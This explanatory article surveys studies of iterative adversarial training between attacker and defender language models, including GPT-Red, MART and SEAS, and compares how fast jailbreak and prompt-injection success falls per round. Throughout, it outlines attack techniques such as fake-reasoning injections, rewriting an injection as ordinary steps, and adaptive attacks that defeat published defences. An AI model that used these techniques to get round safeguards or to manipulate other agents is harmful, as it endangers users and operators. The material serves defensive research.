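*MART*, by Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), is an early study with figures for every round. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-65B to follow ordinary instructions, with very little safety training, then used one copy as the target and another as the attacker. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts modelled on earlier successful ones, and a reward model scored the target's answers for safety. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker, and answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness became training data for the target.

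The team tested the target on two fixed sets of prompts that it had kept out of training. SafeEval has 752 harmful prompts from the same human-written collection as the training prompts, and the other set has 2,312 prompts from Anthropic. Ge and colleagues also recorded how often the attacker's newest prompts worked. The figures are the shares of prompts that drew an unsafe answer:

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
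|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's set | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the trained attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

In the tests by Ge and colleagues, the attack success rate on SafeEval fell by 84.7% over four rounds, or about 37% per round. The trained attacker did slightly better after the second round than after the first, and after the fourth it still succeeded about twice as often as the SafeEval prompts. Ge and colleagues stopped there because an attacker that succeeds only 10% of the time produces too little training data. They expected further progress to require other attack methods or human attackers.

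The measured speed also depends on who or what judges the answers. Human raters found unsafe answers to 17.2% of SafeEval prompts before training and 8.0% after, a fall of only 17% per round. The reward model flagged almost twice as many answers as people did at the start, but only 60% as many at the end. Since the reward model had also selected the training answers, the target may have learned to write answers that it scores well, even when they are unsafe. However, the reward model also flagged only about half as many answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 as people did, so it may instead miss many of the failures of safer models.

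Diao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAS*, saved every version of the attacker and the target, so each model's progress can be measured separately. Their target was Llama-3-8B without safety training. In each of three rounds, the attacker wrote five prompts for each of 5,000 seeds, and the target answered each prompt five times. The classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled each round's 125,000 results. The target then trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, and the attacker on pairs of successful and failed prompts.

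The researchers then ran every attacker against every target. The figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| | Original target | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Attacker after round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| Attacker after round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Attacker after round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

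A developer who kept testing with the original attacker would see the attack success rate fall from 54.9% to 3.1%, a factor of 0.38 per round. But the target became no safer against an attacker trained for as many rounds as it was. That attacker's success rates were 54.9%, 59.0%, 51.5% and 74.0%.

Each update lowered the success rate of the attacker that had supplied its training data. The first cut it from 54.9% to 16.4%, the second from 59.0% to 14.6%, and the third from 51.5% to 24.9%. Each time, updating the attacker then restored most or all of the lost success. On a fixed set of about 2,000 test prompts, success fell from 62.2% to 21.4%, then 11.0%, then 7.0%, so this recovery doesn't show up in those results.

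### Longer series

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports on a similar contest with 12 defender updates. Its companion paper, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), describes the procedure. In each round, the attacker trains twice, each time writing 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. The defender then trains once on pairs of answers. Some pairs favour a short refusal over the harmful answer it gave, and others reward it for continuing to answer harmless requests.

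The defender learned these pairs well. Its training loss, averaged over the last 20 pairs of an update, fell from 0.62 in the first round to between 0.02 and 0.06 in the last two. But the attacker kept improving. Its success rate rose from 16–34% in iterations 7 to 12 of its training to 57–65% in iterations 21 to 24. Against a defender that was never updated, the success rate in iterations 21 to 24 was 51–67%, so the 12 updates had made no clear difference by the end. The experiment used a single random seed, and each defender update took only about 12 optimiser steps, so more training per round might have changed the outcome.

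Two other studies ran for eight and ten rounds, but they improved a defence around the model rather than the model's weights. *AEGIS* (2025) evolves a written prompt that tells a model how to detect injected instructions. On a fixed set of 143 malicious articles, the share the model missed fell from 92% to 25% in two iterations, then to 22%, 21% and 16% after four, six and eight. False alarms on 100 harmless articles rose from 1% to 12%. The evolving attacker reached a 100% success rate against a separate, human-written defence, but this doesn't show how it would have done against the improved prompts.

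*EvoDefense* (2026) refines a defence that treats the protected model as a black box. On Qwen-7B-chat, the PAIR attack's success rate on HarmBench requests fell from 8.1% with one round of defence to 2.8% with two. Beyond two to five rounds, the results mostly levelled off or fluctuated. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack succeeded on 4.4% of requests after one round and after two, but on 6.6% after five. If the test used 320 requests, which would fit these percentages, the rise is seven requests and could be due to chance.

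*CHASE* tested whether a round of training against one attacker helps against others. One round cut the average StrongREJECT score by 43.2% across five attack methods not used in training. The score for PAIR fell by only 20 to 28%, and on one of the two test sets, the score for requests translated into less widely used languages rose from 0.040 to 0.115. The attacker used in training wrote only single prompts in English-style framings such as fiction, which may be why PAIR's repeated rewriting and the translations were harder to resist.

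### The factors side by side

The table lists the series that have a clear start and end. "Learns" means that the attacker trains again, or searches again, on each new version of the defender:

| Study and attacker | Used in training? | Learns? | Start | End | Rounds | Factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues: SafeEval prompts | No | No | 31.4% | 4.8% | 4 | 0.63 |
| Same prompts, human raters | No | No | 17.2% | 8.0% | 4 | 0.83 |
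| Same study: trained attacker | Yes | Yes | 29.7% | 10.2% | 3 | 0.70 |
| Diao and colleagues: fixed test prompts | No | No | 62.2% | 7.0% | 3 | 0.48 |
| Same study: original attacker | Yes | No | 54.9% | 3.1% | 3 | 0.38 |
| Same study: current attacker | Yes | Yes | 54.9% | 74.0% | 3 | 1.10 |
| *AEGIS*: malicious articles missed | No | No | 92% | 16% | 8 | 0.80 |

Comparing the factors does not show which method works best, because a round involves a different amount of work in each study. One defender update in the 12-round contest took about 12 optimiser steps, while each round in Diao and colleagues' study used 125,000 labelled answers. The starting points also differ. A target with no safety training has many easy failures, and the first round removes most of them.

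Diao and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing a version of Ge and colleagues' method on their own prompts. Attack success fell from 67.9% to 32.9% between its first and second saved models, a factor of 0.48. The first round of Diao and colleagues' own method had a factor of 0.34 from a similar starting level. But the version of Ge and colleagues' method they tested shows the attacker three example prompts, which Ge and colleagues had found less effective than showing it one.

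How the defender trains can matter as much as the attacks. *CoER* (2026), a study of prompt injection, tested two defenders against the same six frozen attackers. The attackers succeeded between 0.18% and 0.47% of the time against a defender that had gone through a stage of supervised training, and between 15.10% and 31.29% of the time against one that had skipped that stage and continued with reinforcement learning alone. Self-RedTeam and PIPETTE are missing from the table because they report results only for the model before training and the finished model.

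### Rounds, computation and unfamiliar attacks

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how rounds of adversarial training affected language models of many sizes, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used classifiers, because it is easy to tell when a classifier is wrong. They fine-tuned the models for tasks such as recognising spam. Attack success was the share of inputs that a model got right before the attack and wrong after it.

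The main attack was GCG, a gradient-guided search that adds a short string to the end of an input. It had full access to the model and searched separately for each input. In each round, the researchers added 200 new attacks on the current model, both successful and unsuccessful, to a store, then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the store and from ordinary data. They saved the model after each round and later ran new GCG searches on the saved versions. The evaluation therefore used the same search method as training, though it could find new strings for each model.

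On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, so each round multiplied it by at most 0.74 on average. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same level. Any advantage they had at the start persisted but did not grow.

Training against one attack also helped against some others. Models trained against GCG resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its string one token at a time, and the benefit was still growing when training ended. Training on a much weaker attack, which adds random tokens, helped less. It cut GCG's success on small models from above 95% to below 75% and reduced it less on larger models.

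The limits of the training were clearer when the attacker ran the same search for the same kind of string but put it elsewhere in the input. When the attacker inserted it 90% of the way through instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or levelled off. When the attacker put it at the beginning, the rounds of training helped little, and no model of any size was reliably protected.

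Howe and colleagues also compared the computation that each side needs. For every amount D of computation spent on adversarial training, they found the amount A that the attacker needed to reach 2% success. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the points lie roughly on a line, so

$$A\ \propto\ D^{\,s}$$

where s is the slope. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the training computation would raise the attacker's cost by only 41%. An attacker who also doubled its spending would then come out ahead. On the spam task, s was below 1 for every model size, so attack success rises if both sides double their computation. The slope was even worse for the defender when the attack or the position of the string was new.

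Larger models shifted the whole line in the defender's favour. If this continues, a large enough model would take more compute to attack than to defend, but this extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues point out that GCG is an inefficient way to find training examples, and that searching over internal activations might improve the defender's slope.

### GPT-Red and successive releases of GPT-5

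The largest published example of this kind of training is GPT-Red, an attacker OpenAI described in July 2026. Each step of its self-play training begins with one defender from a collection and a task, such as a coding job or a web search. The training program also chooses a place where an outsider could plant text and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking a password.

GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender and read its responses before submitting a final attack. Fixed rules and language models then check that the attack stays within the threat model, and an attack outside it earns no reward. The defender resumes its task with the planted text in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, the defender earns one if it resists and completes the user's task, and both models then update.

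OpenAI uses the collection of defenders to keep the attacks varied. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks that worked on one of them against the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each defender. GPT-Red itself started from GPT-5.5 and trained against models up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training run used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

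In OpenAI's smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success against its training partner rose and fell repeatedly as the defender closed one weakness and the attacker found the next. Meanwhile, the defender's resistance to separate test attacks rose almost steadily, faster and further than in training against a frozen attacker, even one that could try out drafts. Later attackers were also better than earlier ones against nearly every saved defender, as in the experiment by Diao and colleagues. OpenAI published these results as curves, without a success rate for each round.

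GPT-Red finished training before OpenAI used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI then tested the new model in several ways:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacker | Could it adapt to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning | Stored attacks from a specialised training run | No | 4.1% succeed, down from 94.8% on GPT-5.1 |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | By trying out drafts | 0.05% succeed |
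| Scenarios from a 2025 public contest | GPT-Red | By trying out drafts | Under 4% succeed |
| Human attacks from that contest | Stored attacks | No | None succeeded |
| Strongest and least familiar attacks | Stored attacks and new task types | No | Defender succeeds in 50 to 89% of cases |

In a fake-reasoning attack, the planted text imitates the defender's reasoning, and the defender treats it as its own. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this class of attack. OpenAI's announcement, which gives rounder figures than the paper, puts the success rate above 95% on GPT-5.1 and below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

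The fall in attack success from 95% to 4% happened over several releases, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many rounds of training it took. If the fall were spread evenly over the five version steps from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6, each step would multiply the success rate by 0.53. But the versions also differ in their other training, and OpenAI made its attackers stronger along the way. It is also unclear when OpenAI began training on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, since the paper says GPT-5.2 and the announcement says GPT-5.3.

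The last row of the table is the most informative about the remaining failures. OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one data set from each area, and all of agentic coding, out of training. GPT-5.6 passed just over half of the tests in the hardest of these sets and 89% in the easiest. Some of the failures come from ambiguous tasks or grading errors, which OpenAI says can keep any model from a perfect score, but the paper does not report how many.

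A persistent attacker can still succeed even at the low rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a success rate of about 3.8% for the stronger injections and notes that a sizeable number would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them at that rate would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI ran the contest scenarios without the additional safeguards that surround its deployed products, so real attackers should succeed somewhat less often.

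All of these figures come from OpenAI, which keeps GPT-Red internal, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests with it. GPT-Red is a strong attacker that broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases on the contest scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. However, it had trained against GPT-5.5 and earlier models, not GPT-5.6. In the experiment by Diao and colleagues, an attacker trained against earlier targets succeeded 24.9% of the time against the newest one, and 74.0% after one more round of training. The closest equivalent of that second figure for GPT-5.6 would come from a version of GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.6 itself.

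GPT-Red has also had less training on images, on attacks spread over a conversation, and on requests for forbidden information. The low success rates for prompt injection are therefore weak evidence of how often these other attacks would succeed.

### Attackers who study the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, shows that a reported attack success rate can be far below what a determined attacker would achieve. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero, based on tests that used either a fixed list of attacks or a weak automated search that took no account of the defence.

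Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence's design and used much more computation to run them. They used general methods, including gradient-guided search, reinforcement learning, random search and human guidance. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. For any of these defences with a reported attack success rate near zero, the attacker gap in the original test was therefore about 0.9 or more.

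The 12 defences used a range of techniques, so the result doesn't measure what rounds of adversarial training achieve. It does show that a defence can have an attack success rate near zero against a fixed list of attacks and above 90% against someone who has studied it. Every row in the table of factors where the attacker does not learn may therefore not hold against an attacker who does.

Much smaller changes to an attack can also matter. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CoDeL*, rewrote 48 prompt injections from the AgentDojo benchmark by hand. They kept the attacker's goal, the place of the injection and the tool it misused. But instead of giving a direct order, each new version worked the harmful step into a plausible sequence of ordinary ones. The figures are the shares of the 48 attacks that succeeded:

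| Defence | Original attacks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| TSGuard | 8.3% | 54.2% |

Meta-SecAlign trains the model itself, while the other two defenses check what the agent reads or does. Successful attacks on Meta-SecAlign rose from three to ten, so the size of its increase is a rough estimate. Yang and colleagues designed a training method to address this weakness. Its attacker searches for injections that succeed and for ones the defender notices late, and each round builds on what it learned in earlier rounds. They report that attack success fell from 36.4% to 4.2% across three benchmarks.

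### Whether the decline is geometric

In the published series, later rounds mostly removed a smaller share of the remaining failures. The four rounds multiplied the failure rate by 0.49, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.82 on SafeEval, and by 0.56, 0.66, 0.73 and 0.95 on Anthropic's prompts. The three rounds of Diao and colleagues multiplied it by 0.34, 0.51 and 0.64 on the fixed test prompts. An attacker that finds some kinds of failure much more easily than others would produce this pattern. Ten more rounds at a constant factor of 0.63 would cut the remaining failures by 99%, but these series suggest a slower decline.

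Three or four rounds are too few to say what kind of curve this is. The table compares the SafeEval results with three simple curves: a constant factor of 0.625, a power law in which the rate is 31.4% divided by (t + 1)^1.17 after t rounds, and a decline that levels off at 4%:

| Round | Measured | Constant factor | Power law | Levelling off at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.4% | 31.4% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
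| 1 | 15.4% | 19.6% | 14.0% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 12.3% | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.7% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 10 | – | 0.3% | 1.9% | 4.0% |

The constant-factor curve fits worst. It is too high by 4.2 percentage points after the first round, about three times the standard error for 752 prompts. The other two curves fit about equally well, but by round 10 one predicts half as many failures as the other. The last measured round reduced unsafe answers on SafeEval from 44 to 36, too small a change to show whether the decline was stopping. The rounds also differed, because Ge and colleagues used extra methods to collect training answers in the first round and again near the end.

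Continuing to round 10 with the same prompts would probably have shown which of the three curves fits best, because they predict about 2, 14 and 30 unsafe answers at that point. A shortage of successful attacks to train on prevented this.

The longer series are also inconclusive. In *AEGIS*, the share of missed attacks fell by almost half per iteration at first, then by about 7% per iteration after the second. Gains in *EvoDefense* levelled off within a few rounds. Neither retrained a model. Attack success against the classifiers of Howe and colleagues kept falling, to below 5%, but the attacker's method stayed the same. Results are mixed where the attacker trained for as long as the defender. The attacker's success rate fell to 10% in the study by Ge and colleagues and rose to 74% in the one by Diao and colleagues. In the 12-round contest, it ended at about the same level as against a defender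 that had never trained.
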